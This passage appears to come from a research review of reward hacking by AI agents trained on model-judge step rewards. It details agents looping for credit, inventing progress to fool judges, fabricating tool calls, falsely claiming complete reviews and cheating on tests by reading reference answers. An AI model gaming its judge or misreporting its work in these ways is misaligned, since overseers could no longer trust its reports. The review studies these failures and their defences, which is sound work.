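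The agent gains almost nothing by misleading the model in the last check, because the highest reward it can get there is 0. But these rules hardly discourage wasted steps. The restaurant agent could move back and forth between restaurants and results forever without a penalty, because each move changes the address. It can also click an optional field without a penalty, because the click lands on a field. It can even click a button that does nothing repeatedly, because the program checks for a button before it checks whether the screen changed.

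Guo and colleagues rely on the judge that scores the whole attempt to penalize circling. Besides task completion, it rates efficiency from 1 to 5, with lower marks for redundant steps and circular navigation. The penalty therefore depends on a model detecting loops, and Lù and colleagues found that model judges often overlook them. After training, the share of WebArena tasks that the agent completed at least once in five tries rose from 27.4 to 38.1 percent. The training used the benchmark's own tasks but not their answers. Guo and colleagues didn't count wasted steps or train an agent without the rules, so the result doesn't show whether the rules made a difference.

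Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, ask whether a step added anything new. The value of a page may not be clear until much later, for instance when the agent types in an address that it read ten steps earlier. StainFlow therefore scores a finished attempt by tracking details that matter to the task, such as a name or a date. A detail gets a high value when a vision-language model sees it on the screen, and the value fades after it disappears. When a step looks important, the judge gathers other steps from anywhere in the attempt that involve the same details. It accepts the step as a key step only if the evidence establishes a relevant fact that earlier key steps had not. The reward is

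$$\hat r_t=0.4\,p_t+0.6\,k_t$$

where $p_t$ is the weighted average of the details' current values and $k_t$ is 1 for a key step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the restaurant agent's results page shows three of four equally important details, each with a value of 0.9. The average is 0.675, so the step earns 0.27, or 0.87 if it is also a key step. Returning to the page without learning anything new still earns something, but not the extra 0.6.

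Hao and colleagues trained a phone agent with these rewards. It succeeded on 62.3 percent of tasks and took 18.36 steps on average, while an agent trained on outcome rewards alone succeeded on 54.3 percent and took 20.95 steps. In a comparison with a smaller judge, they removed the key steps and rewarded only the visible details. Failed attempts then earned an average of 0.62 per step, compared with 0.41 under the full method, so an agent could score well just by staying on relevant screens. The agent didn't seem to exploit this much, since it took 20.8 steps on average, slightly fewer than the 21.7 before training. Its success rate was about 4 percentage points lower than with the full method.

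But average length is a poor measure of waste, because an agent that succeeds more often also tends to finish sooner. Hao and colleagues also don't test whether the agent used the information it saw, which Ma and colleagues try to do. A restaurant agent that opened the right page and then ignored it would still get credit for the page.

Of these five studies, only *Lean4AgenticRL* measured an increase in empty actions after training with a judge's scores. Ma and colleagues observed tool use narrowing, but they did not use a step reward. Chen and colleagues measured redundant steps, which decreased. *OpAgent* and *StainFlow* include safeguards against wasted steps but don't count them. Whether a web agent loops more often after training on learned step scores is still unmeasured.

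### When going back is the right move

A penalty for returning to a page also applies to useful returns, such as when the agent is correcting a mistake or checking that the site saved a change. Chen and colleagues note that loops in their tree can represent corrections.

Their scoring rule can still give a useless action a higher score than a correction. The progress score is the length of the shortest route divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest steps still needed. Suppose the shortest booking takes nine steps, and the agent has searched, opened a restaurant and found it full. If it returns to the results, it has taken three steps and needs eight more, so its progress score is 9/11, or 0.82. If it opens the restaurant's photo gallery instead, it needs ten more steps, because it must come back through two pages, and its progress score is 9/13, or 0.69. The rule multiplies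 the progress score by 3 and adds 2 points for a valid action that worked, so opening the gallery scores 4.08. Returning to the results scores only 3.45 after the loop penalty, so training would favour opening the gallery.

The order is the same for any weight in the range that Chen and colleagues use. It reverses only if no recorded attempt recovered from the gallery, because the tree then contains no route from there to a booking. TGPO had the highest success rate on both sets of tasks, so mistakes like this can't have done much damage overall, but they might do more harm to an agent that had to recover from many wrong turns.

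The results also suggest that developers shouldn't try to eliminate every repeated step. KTO-Tree wasted slightly fewer steps than TGPO on Mind2Web but succeeded 4 points less often. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, OS-Themis, a rival method, took slightly fewer steps than StainFlow and succeeded slightly less often. The differences in step counts are too small to show that the extra steps helped.

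A better rule would account for what has changed since the last visit. The tool-call penalty does this in part, because it allows the agent to rerun a test within a stage after making an edit. That exception works well for software, where little changes unless the agent changes it. But on a website, another customer might cancel a booking, so an agent that reloads the page to look for a free table could be doing what the user wants.

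StainFlow's requirement of a new fact handles more of these cases, since a table that has just become free is new information. But an agent that opens ten restaurant pages may also learn ten new facts, and whether it needed them depends on the task. A program can count repeated pages, but StainFlow's rule needs a model judge to decide which facts are new and relevant, and the agent could learn to game that judge too.

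## Can an agent earn credit for steps it only describes?

An agent can earn credit for a step it never performed if the judge accepts the agent's own account as evidence. The agents in the previous section had to at least issue a command or open a page, but an agent can write "reservation confirmed" without pressing the button. Researchers have measured how easily such claims mislead judges of web trajectories. There is also evidence that training can lead a model to exploit this weakness, but it comes from a model that predicts what an agent will observe, not from a web agent.

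### The same clicks with different reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) first compares two live web agents that ran on the same model, GPT-5-mini, and differed only in how they were instructed to write their reasoning. One described problems plainly, while the other wrote confidently and played them down. They succeeded about equally often on 50 booking, shopping and navigation tasks. But GLM-4.1V, acting as judge, overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o overstated it by 22.9. Some of this error would probably have occurred without the confident writing, since GPT-4o also approves many failures that come with honest reasoning.

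Telling an agent to sound confident can also change what it does next. For their main test, the researchers therefore took 800 finished web trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite only the reasoning, leaving all actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine vision-language models judged both versions.

The researchers used two main measures. The false positive rate is the share of failed trajectories that the judge approves. The flip rate covers only the trajectories that the judge rejected with the original reasoning, and gives the share that it approves after the rewriting:

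$$\text{flip rate}=P(\text{approved after rewriting}\mid\text{rejected before})$$

GPT-4o approved 29 of every 100 failed trajectories when they included the original reasoning and about 56 when the reasoning described invented progress. About 30 of its 71 original rejections became approvals, a flip rate of 42 percent, while about two of its original approvals became rejections.

The researchers tried five ways of rewriting the agent's reasoning. Two changed only the tone, making it sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by describing progress that had not happened, blaming slow or confusing pages for the agent's behaviour, or redefining the task so that the agent seemed to have done what the user wanted.

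False claims of progress misled the judges most. They raised the false positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points, while a confident tone typically added 5 to 10. Careful-sounding reasoning had less effect. In one task, the agent had to find a hotel package starting on March 30, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the trajectory because the agent clicked March 31. It approved a version rewritten to claim that the agent had selected March 30, although the record still showed the click on March 31.

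Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points with screenshots and by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions. Difficulty reading screenshots therefore doesn't fully explain these errors.

A judge's ordinary accuracy also poorly predicted how much invented progress would affect it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score, which combines the share of successes a judge finds with the share of its approvals that are right. But invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by about 27 points and Claude's by about 7.5.

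GPT-5 decided which of the 500 newly collected trajectories had succeeded, and the other 300 came with labels from AgentRewardBench, an expert-reviewed collection. One person checked GPT-5's verdicts on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. However, the scores that two Claude models got on the same check imply that it included only two or four examples of either successes or failures, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-5 recognizes the rarer result. A few wrong labels would hardly change the main finding, though, since they can't explain why a judge changes its verdict when only the reasoning differs.

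### What a false claim could earn in training

The judges in *Gaming the Judge* scored whole trajectories, and the researchers did not train an agent on those verdicts. But we can use the judges' error rates to roughly estimate the incentive that such training would create.

Suppose a web agent succeeds at 20 percent of its tasks and GPT-4o decides its outcome reward. GPT-4o approved 92 percent of successes and 29 percent of failures when it read the original reasoning. An honest agent would therefore win approval in about 42 percent of attempts:

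$$0.2\times0.92+0.8\times0.29\approx0.42$$

If the agent learned to invent progress, GPT-4o would approve 56 percent of its failures. Assuming GPT-4o still approved 92 percent of successes, its overall approval rate would rise to about 63 percent. To reach that rate honestly, the agent would have to raise its true success rate from 20 to about 55 percent, which is probably much harder to learn than changing a few sentences.

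With o4-mini as the judge, the same habit would earn only as much extra reward as raising the true success rate from 20 to 28 percent, so a more resistant judge greatly reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. The estimate also assumes a trained agent's claims would be about as persuasive as Claude's, but training might produce more persuasive ones.

It isn't clear whether a judge that scores single steps is easier or harder to mislead than one that scores whole trajectories. A judge given screenshots from before and after an action only has to check one claim against them, which should be easier. But Web-Shepherd scores an action from the current page, before the agent takes it, so it can't check whether the action worked. WebArbiter's preference for a wrong click with a fitting explanation, mentioned earlier, suggests that an agent's reasoning can sway scores for single steps too.

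If training adds up step scores, an agent may also collect credit for the same claim at every step that repeats it. A judge that scores the whole trajectory can wrongly credit the claim only once per attempt.

### Warnings, rubrics and repeated votes

The simplest remedy in *Gaming the Judge* is a warning. The judge's instructions tell it to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. The table shows how much invented progress raised the false positive rate, in percentage points, with and without this warning:

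| Judge | False positive rate with original reasoning (%) | Increase without a warning | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9 | 36 | 32 |

The warning helped least with Pixtral, which was already the most lenient of the nine judges. Its increase fell by only 4 points.

The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the judge first lists the key points the task requires, then checks the trajectory against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. Even with a rubric, the judge may accept the agent's claim that a filter is on without checking the page.

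More computation helped mainly against a confident tone. With a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4, a confident tone raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by about a third less. Invented progress still raised it by about 24 or 25 percentage points, compared with 27 before. (The researchers report these rises as 84 and 93 percentage points, but the figures match the other results only as increases relative to GPT-4o's original rate.) Claude Sonnet 4 also resisted invented progress better when it could reason for longer, but the effect didn't disappear.

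Like Andrade and colleagues' remedy for agreement bias, these remedies made judges miss more real successes. Stronger measures reduced the flip rate by as much as 30 to 40 percent, but the share of successes the judges approved fell by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly made the judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

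### When training finds the judge's favourite words

Qwen-AgentWorld is a model trained to imitate the environments that agents work in. It predicts what an agent will observe next, such as the output of a command or the text of a web page, based on the agent's action and what came before it. Developers can train agents on these predictions instead of running a real computer or website. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team describes how the model learned to game its judge during reinforcement learning.

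The judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier observations. The reward was the average rating multiplied by five, so it ranged from 5 to 25. The model learned to praise its own output within the predictions, for example by stating that an operation had succeeded and every field was correctly filled in. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised its score without making the predictions more accurate.

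Qwen-AgentWorld's self-praise is closer to gaming a step reward than anything in *Gaming the Judge*, because the judge scored one prediction at a time and training reinforced the behaviour. It also shows that a model can learn to praise itself without being told to write persuasively. But Qwen-AgentWorld was predicting observations and had no task to complete, and the team describes the behaviour without saying how often it occurred. A web agent's judge also sees real screenshots, which the agent can't simply write.

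The team used three fixes:

- The model marks where its prediction begins and ends, and a program passes only that part to the judge. The judge never sees the model's reasoning, so praise there earns nothing.
- The judge's instructions distinguish parts of the prediction with only one right answer from parts that can vary. The judge must compare the fixed parts exactly, so an added compliment gets no credit there.
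- For some of the training data, a program checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and this check in a ratio of 9 to 1.

The third fix offers limited protection if the ratio sets the weight of each reward. Failing the program's check would then lower the combined reward by 2.5 points. But if praise raised each of the judge's five ratings by 1, it would add 5 points to the judge's score and 4.5 to the combined reward. Praise would therefore still increase the combined reward even if it made the prediction fail the check, so preventing this depends largely on the other two fixes.

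The Qwen Team also tried showing the judge the real observation and having it choose the closer of two predictions, one from the model in training and one from its starting version. That should make empty praise less useful, but the model learned slowly. A win or loss carried little information, and the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible.

For a web agent, marked boundaries would have to cover more than the reasoning, because the agent can also put text on the page. The restaurant agent could type "table reserved for Friday at 7 pm" into the notes field of the booking form, and those words would appear in the next screenshot. A judge would have to recognize that the agent, not the restaurant, wrote them.

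Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a similar problem in a system that reviews contracts. The agent explained why a clause broke the rules, and a model judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. A second model repeatedly rewrote the agent's instructions and kept changes that raised the score. After finding that certain terms scored well with the judge, it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

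Some of the new passes may have been deserved. Wahi also describes the judge rejecting a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase, so the fixed passage may have helped other good explanations pass. The test sets that used this scoring had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The system changed only the agent's instructions, not its weights. Still, it found the words the judge rewarded without being told them, by trying changes and keeping whatever scored well, which is roughly how reinforcement learning would find them.

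### Tool calls that never happened

Even when no judge is training them, models report actions they did not take. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 13 agents' answers with records of their calls to simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 percent of attempts, depending on the model. These are minimum rates because the detection rules could miss some made-up results.

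Much of the fabrication of tool results came from the software that ran the agents. A model could write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, so it had to make up the result of the call. The software then accepted the answer without running the call. Software that stopped the model after each call would prevent many of these cases, so the rates reflect the set-up as much as the models. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

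The study also shows how much credit made-up results can earn. On the same 306 attempts by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which rarely ran its tools, a simple text comparison marked 63.4 percent as correct, while a program that checked the calls and their results accepted only 5.6 percent. Human reviewers made the same mistake in a sample of 100 attempts, where Gurram found eight answers that at least two of the three reviewers accepted even though the agent had run no tool. The reviewers could compare each answer only with a description of the task, much like a judge that can't see the booking system.

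In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models, most of them in their developers' commercial software. They asked coding agents to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code for a payment service, and checked the record of tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. The check was lenient, since a file counted as opened if one distinctive line from it appeared in the record. Another model then read each agent's final report alongside the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had admitted to not opening them.

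Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, they claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5 percent they didn't mention the gap. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Runs with every file opened (%) | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap (%) | Incomplete runs: did not mention it (%) | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review (%) |
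|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0 | 5.1 | 37.3 | 57.6 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 73.7 |
| All twelve models | 32.1 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 52.8 |

Smyth and colleagues hid faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the faults, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that opened every file. A judge that gave credit based on the claim would therefore often reward a review that missed something important.

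The file sets were large and the researchers designed them to test thoroughness, so the rates don't apply to agent tasks in general. Reviewing dozens of similar files is also more repetitive than booking a table. But a web agent asked to compare every restaurant in a district would have a similar incentive to open five pages and report on twenty.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, but they did not test this. Their best evidence is that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for reporting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that change and still claimed a full review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs.

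METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A record of tool calls therefore protects against false claims only if the software writes it and the agent can't write to it.

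### Hiding the reasoning or asking for proof

One way to stop a judge from believing false reasoning is to hide all reasoning from it, as ClawGUI does. *Gaming the Judge* tested the effect of removing the original, unmanipulated reasoning. Most of the judges then approved fewer real successes, and o4-mini's approval rate for them fell the most, from 80 percent to about 67 percent. The share of approvals that were correct hardly improved.

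The researchers think judges need the reasoning to interpret some actions. If the restaurant agent clicks an unlabelled icon, a sentence saying it wants to open the calendar makes the click much easier to understand. A possible compromise is to keep statements about what the agent intends and remove statements about what it has achieved. *Gaming the Judge* did not test this compromise, and the agent could still mix the two kinds of statement.

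Hiding the reasoning from the judge also helps in training, because a judge that never sees the reasoning cannot directly reward persuasive reasoning over honest reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* cites earlier evidence that models can learn to conceal misbehaviour when training penalizes them for what a monitor finds in their reasoning. Even with its reasoning hidden, the agent can still make claims in its final message, which the judge may need to read if the task was to find an answer.

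*SmartSnap* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, takes the opposite approach and makes the agent prove its claims. When a phone agent finishes, it submits a final message and the numbers of the steps that show its success. A program retrieves each chosen action with the observation that followed it:

$$\text{evidence}=\{(a_t,s_{t+1}) : t\in E\}$$

Here $E$ is the set of step numbers that the agent chose, $a_t$ is an action and $s_{t+1}$ is what the agent observed next. The agent can't rewrite either the actions or the observations. The judge must tie each factual statement in its verdict to evidence and treat anything not shown as not done. If the restaurant agent never pressed the reserve button, it can't submit that step, so claiming "reservation confirmed" should earn nothing. The agent can also take extra actions to produce better proof, such as opening the user's list of bookings after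 pressing the button. Proof-of-Use also makes agents cite what their tools returned, but it tests whether they used the information, not whether they finished the task.

The reward has four parts:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{validity}}+R_{\text{complete}}+R_{\text{concise}}$$

The first part penalizes formatting errors. The second gives a small reward, such as 0.5, for relevant evidence, even if it shows that the agent failed. The third gives 1 if the evidence proves success and 0 otherwise, and the last subtracts a little for each piece of evidence.

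These rules don't discourage false claims as much as they could. Suppose the restaurant agent fails and submits two relevant steps, with 0.05 deducted for each. It gets 0.4 if it admits the failure, 0.4 if it claims success and the judge rejects the claim, and 1.4 if the judge believes the claim. The agent therefore never lowers its reward by claiming success. A penalty for rejected claims would change that, though it would also punish an agent that succeeded but chose poor evidence.

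Because SmartSnap trains with GRPO, the reward for relevant evidence can also determine which attempts are reinforced when they all fail, strongly reinforcing those that only reached a relevant screen. That may be useful early in training, but an agent could settle for opening the booking form and submitting it as evidence. It gets this reward only once per attempt, so circling between pages doesn't increase it.

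SmartSnap's largest weakness is that the agent chooses what the judge sees, so genuine evidence can still be misleading. Suppose the agent selects Friday at step 4, accidentally changes it to Saturday at step 6, and presses the reserve button at step 8. If the confirmation page shows only a booking number, the agent can submit steps 4 and 8 and leave out step 6. The judge must treat anything not shown as not having happened. This rule prevents the agent from getting credit for success it hasn't proved, but here it makes the judge assume that the change to Saturday never occurred. The penalty for each piece of evidence gives the agent another reason to leave out step 6. An agent could also hide side effects, such as a second booking at another restaurant.

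The Youtu-Agent Team argues that a full trajectory takes a lot of resources to judge and contains so much irrelevant detail that judges make mistakes. Training with SmartSnap, which combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised success on 138 phone tasks by up to 26 points for models with 8 billion parameters and 17 points for models with 30 billion. These gains are relative to the same models with prompting alone, so they show that agents can learn under this arrangement but don't show whether it prevents more false claims than a judge that sees every step.

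A judge could avoid the selection problem by gathering its own evidence. Hu and colleagues describe ProRe, a method in which the judging model decides what evidence it needs and sends another agent to collect it from the live environment. For the restaurant task, that agent could open the list of bookings and look for a table for four on Friday at 7 pm. The agent being trained would not control where the other agent looked. This takes more work than reading a few screenshots, and it can't recover something that was visible only briefly, but a booking for Friday should still be listed when the judge checks.

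## How often does training on step rewards end in gaming?

There seems to be no published figure for how often web agents trained on a learned step reward end up gaming it. "How often" could also mean the share of training runs in which gaming takes hold, the share of trajectories that contain a gamed step, or the share of all steps that the agent takes only for the score. Suppose a developer trains the restaurant agent ten times, and in one run, or 10 percent of them, it learns to collect useless page visits. In that run the agent produces 100 trajectories of 30 steps each, and 30 of the 3,000 steps, or 1 percent, are useless visits. The share of trajectories that contain gaming is 30 percent if those visits are spread over 30 trajectories, but only 1 percent if they all occur in a single trajectory.

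*Lean4AgenticRL* reports a 66.8 percent rise in repeated commands, but this is a relative increase for one agent, given without the underlying counts, so it is none of these quantities. Experiments in a text game and in mathematics show that gaming can take over a whole run. Audits of other agents found cheating in fewer than 1 percent of trajectories, but they looked for a different kind of behaviour.

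### Higher step scores and fewer wins in a text game

The clearest case of an agent gaming a learned step reward comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to play the game and another model of the same type to score its steps. The method is called AgentPRM, but it is separate from the method of the same name by Xi and colleagues.

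Choudhury estimated the value of each step from the agent's own attempts, which he calls rollouts. The agent plays each game several times, and a program groups the attempts in which it took the same action $a$ after the same history $s$. The value of that action is the average reward that followed it:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in G(s,a)}\;\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the group of attempts, $t$ is the step where the action occurs, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ (usually 0 until the game ends), and $\gamma$ is the discount. Without discounting, the value is the share of those attempts that ended in a win.

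The history includes everything the agent has seen and done, so attempts soon diverge, and Choudhury notes that few states recur. A step that occurs in only one attempt gets full credit if the attempt succeeded and none if it failed, whether or not the step helped. For example, looking into an irrelevant cupboard during a winning game counts as a good step. A reward model can learn that such detours don't matter if it is trained on enough rollouts to include similar ones in lost games. With fewer rollouts, it is more likely to reward some irrelevant steps as progress.

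To train the agent, Choudhury has it write two responses to a recorded situation. The reward model ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked response more likely. Training also penalises the agent for drifting far from the version that produced the rollouts, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar behaviour. This method never adds up step scores, so the agent gains nothing just by taking more steps. It can only gain by finding better actions or actions that the reward model overrates.

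In one of Choudhury's runs, which used a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training updates, from 82 percent to 70 percent, while its average step reward on validation data kept rising. The drop equals about 16 games on a test set the size of Choudhury's. This meets the first section's test for gaming, since the step reward rose without any gain in true success. It may not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, because the agent may still have ended up better than it started. The agent in Choudhury's main experiment won 64.9 percent of games before reinforcement learning, so the final 70 percent is an improvement if this run began with the same agent. Choudhury shows only one such run and doesn't describe what the agent did to earn the higher scores, which could have been anything from needless searching to confident reasoning.

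Choudhury also trained a reward model on 70,000 rollouts to see whether more data would help. He plots success for agents trained with this reward model but not their step rewards, so the paper doesn't show whether the extra rollouts prevented gaming. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 64 to 32 percent before recovering. Choudhury attributes this to noise in the reward model, which is plausible, but without a step reward curve we can't tell whether the agent was exploiting the reward model or learning from bad scores.

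He also looked for a warning sign that would not require measuring success. He trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a different part of the data. Such models may disagree about behaviour unlike anything in their training data, and a developer could treat that disagreement as a warning. But all of their scores rose during training. The models had learned from the same agent's attempts at the same game, so they probably shared many mistakes. In ALFWorld a developer can still use the success rate, because the game reports whether the agent has won, but on live websites someone would have to check the bookings.

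Despite the gaming, repeated training produced a much better agent. After each round, Choudhury collected new rollouts from the latest agent, trained a new reward model on them, and continued training the agent with it. Over three rounds, success rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and finally 88.1 percent, though the last gain was only three games out of 134. Success levelled off within each round. Choudhury attributes this to exploitation of the reward model, but he doesn't show the step rewards for these runs either. The paper's set-up section lists 10,000 rollouts per round, but a later passage attributes the 73.9 percent result to 70,000, so developers can't use these results to work out how many rollouts are enough.

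### Near-perfect scores for wrong answers

The gap between reward and success was much larger in mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The only reward came from a step reward model. One run used a Skywork model that estimates the chance of success after each step, and the solution's reward was the score of its last step. The other run used a Qwen model that looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score.

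With the Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 and the solutions became elaborate, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it has no low-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues' models exploited much the same loophole when they wrote "Thank you" instead of a solution.

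Tiwari and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain with the Skywork reward model came from style. They took the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

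Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43 percent. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores a larger Skywork model gave them by only about 0.02 on average, so the loss probably isn't just a general effect of rephrasing. But Tiwari and colleagues don't report scores for rephrased solutions from before training, which would have been a closer comparison.

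The other 57 percent of the gain may not come from better reasoning. It remained after the solutions were rephrased, so it depends on their content, but a wrong solution can also contain more convincing steps. Since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, gaming could account for much more than 43 percent of the gain. There is no corresponding estimate for the Qwen reward model because its agent had stopped producing solutions to rephrase.

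Both runs ended in gaming, but the conditions made that very likely. The model could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and no outcome reward favoured the ones the model did find. A web agent that already completes a third of its restaurant bookings would make much more real progress for a reward model to reward.

### Why published failures don't give a failure rate

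Cheng and colleagues ran several other experiments that relied on a reward model alone, and in every one the share of correct answers dropped late in training. But when Xi and colleagues trained agents on predicted scores in two text games, the agents improved steadily. The desktop agent that Shang and colleagues trained on both step rewards and an outcome reward also improved. These cases suggest that an outcome reward lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since the agent that learned empty commands and the agent that collapsed under a prediction reward were both trained with one.

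Published runs are not a random sample, so the share of them that failed is not a meaningful estimate of how often training on step rewards ends in gaming. Researchers who study gaming choose conditions likely to produce it, and those who introduce a new step reward have good reason to present the runs that worked.

Counting every collapsed run as gaming would also overstate the rate. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents with outcome rewards alone, and the runs still often collapsed after about 300 updates. Numerical mismatches between the software that ran the agent and the software that trained it contributed to the instability, as did unreliable computing infrastructure. Reducing the infrastructure noise could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 updates to train smoothly up to 1,000.

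Reporting only the best saved version of an agent has the opposite effect. Ivison and colleagues tested the agent every 100 updates and reported the version that did best on an easier benchmark, so that datasets whose runs collapsed late would not look unfairly bad. This is a reasonable way to compare datasets or choose an agent to release. But if Choudhury had reported only the peak of 82 percent, readers would not have known that the agent later fell to 70 percent.

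### What the low counts measured

Three research groups have counted cheating in agents' trajectories directly and found very little. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) examined trajectories of Occamy, an agent for long office tasks that involve files, code and business software. Ivison and colleagues lightly checked the benchmark runs of TMax-9B, one of their command-line agents. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) checked whether choosing among several proposed actions at every step encouraged cheating on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

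| Audit | Cases found | Share of trajectories checked | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accio Team | 4 of 4,352 | 0.09% | One score per attempt |
| Ivison and colleagues | 2 | Number checked not stated | Outcome only |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 17 of 2,300 | 0.74% | No training in the study |

None of these agents was trained on a learned step reward in the study that audited it, so none had the incentive that such training would give a web agent. The audits also looked mostly for cheating on a final test. The Accio Team confirmed a case only if a specific action had manipulated the evaluation, for example by reading hidden answers or fabricating evidence of completion. They did not count ordinary errors or unfinished work, so they would not have counted a restaurant agent that spent 50 steps reopening restaurant pages.

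Bhandari and colleagues checked only attempts that passed the final test, because failed attempts earned no reward. Most of their 17 cases exploited the test or its surroundings. For example, in three attempts at a task about a crashing program, the agent made the program exit early so that the crash never happened. With step rewards, failed attempts do earn reward, as the circling restaurant agent's did.

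One of these cases is relevant to step scores because a model chose the agent's next action by judging which candidate was likely to make real progress. In one task, it chose an attempt to reach the benchmark's online code, on the grounds that the code would probably define the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution. This happened once in 1,870 passing attempts that used a selecting model, and cheating was no more common with selection than without it. But nobody trained the agent on the selecting model's choices, and such training could have reinforced this behavior.

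Both TMax attempts scored 0, so an outcome reward would not have reinforced them. In one, the agent took a secret key directly from the program it was supposed to attack. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. A step reward might have reinforced this second attempt if the judge had accepted the new files as progress.

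The developers had also removed many opportunities to cheat before they counted cases of cheating. Ivison and colleagues used a model to judge their original tasks before training. It marked 76.4 percent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9 percent as giving away the answer. They repaired most of these tasks and dropped the rest. The Accio Team had found agents recovering answers from grading files and public datasets, so it isolated the workspaces and restricted the tools. The team's four confirmed cases all came from repeated attempts at one task, which suggests that a single faulty task can produce most of the cheating in an audit.

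Bhandari and colleagues found wasteful behaviour dozens of times more often than cheating in the same study. They had a model judge look for 28 kinds of bad behaviour on 36 hard tasks. Before they added the selection, the judge marked 24 percent of one agent's trajectories and 42 percent of another's as looping, which meant repeating the same failed action at least three times without changing strategy. It marked 28 and 69 percent as claiming more than the agent's checks had established. These rates come from hard tasks, and the judge may have made mistakes.

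The loops weren't gaming, because no step reward had taught the agents to repeat themselves. Choosing among candidate actions reduced looping by 14 to 18 percentage points, so a model that judges progress can apparently reduce waste when it is used only to select actions. This result doesn't show what happens when an agent trains against the judge and learns which actions it scores too highly.

### When step quality falls and success rises

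Step scores and success can also diverge without any gaming. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on outcomes alone, then compared the quality of their steps with that of the original models' steps. They used two tasks where they could score steps without a learned judge. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen grid without falling into a hole, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent revises a program over several turns, they scored each version by the share of tests it passed.

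The comparison used situations from the trajectories of both the original and the trained model, with 16 actions sampled from each model in each situation. The trained model's actions scored higher in only 46.8 percent of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8 percent in FrozenLake. They should usually have scored higher if training had improved every decision. The trained models still completed more tasks when they had enough turns.

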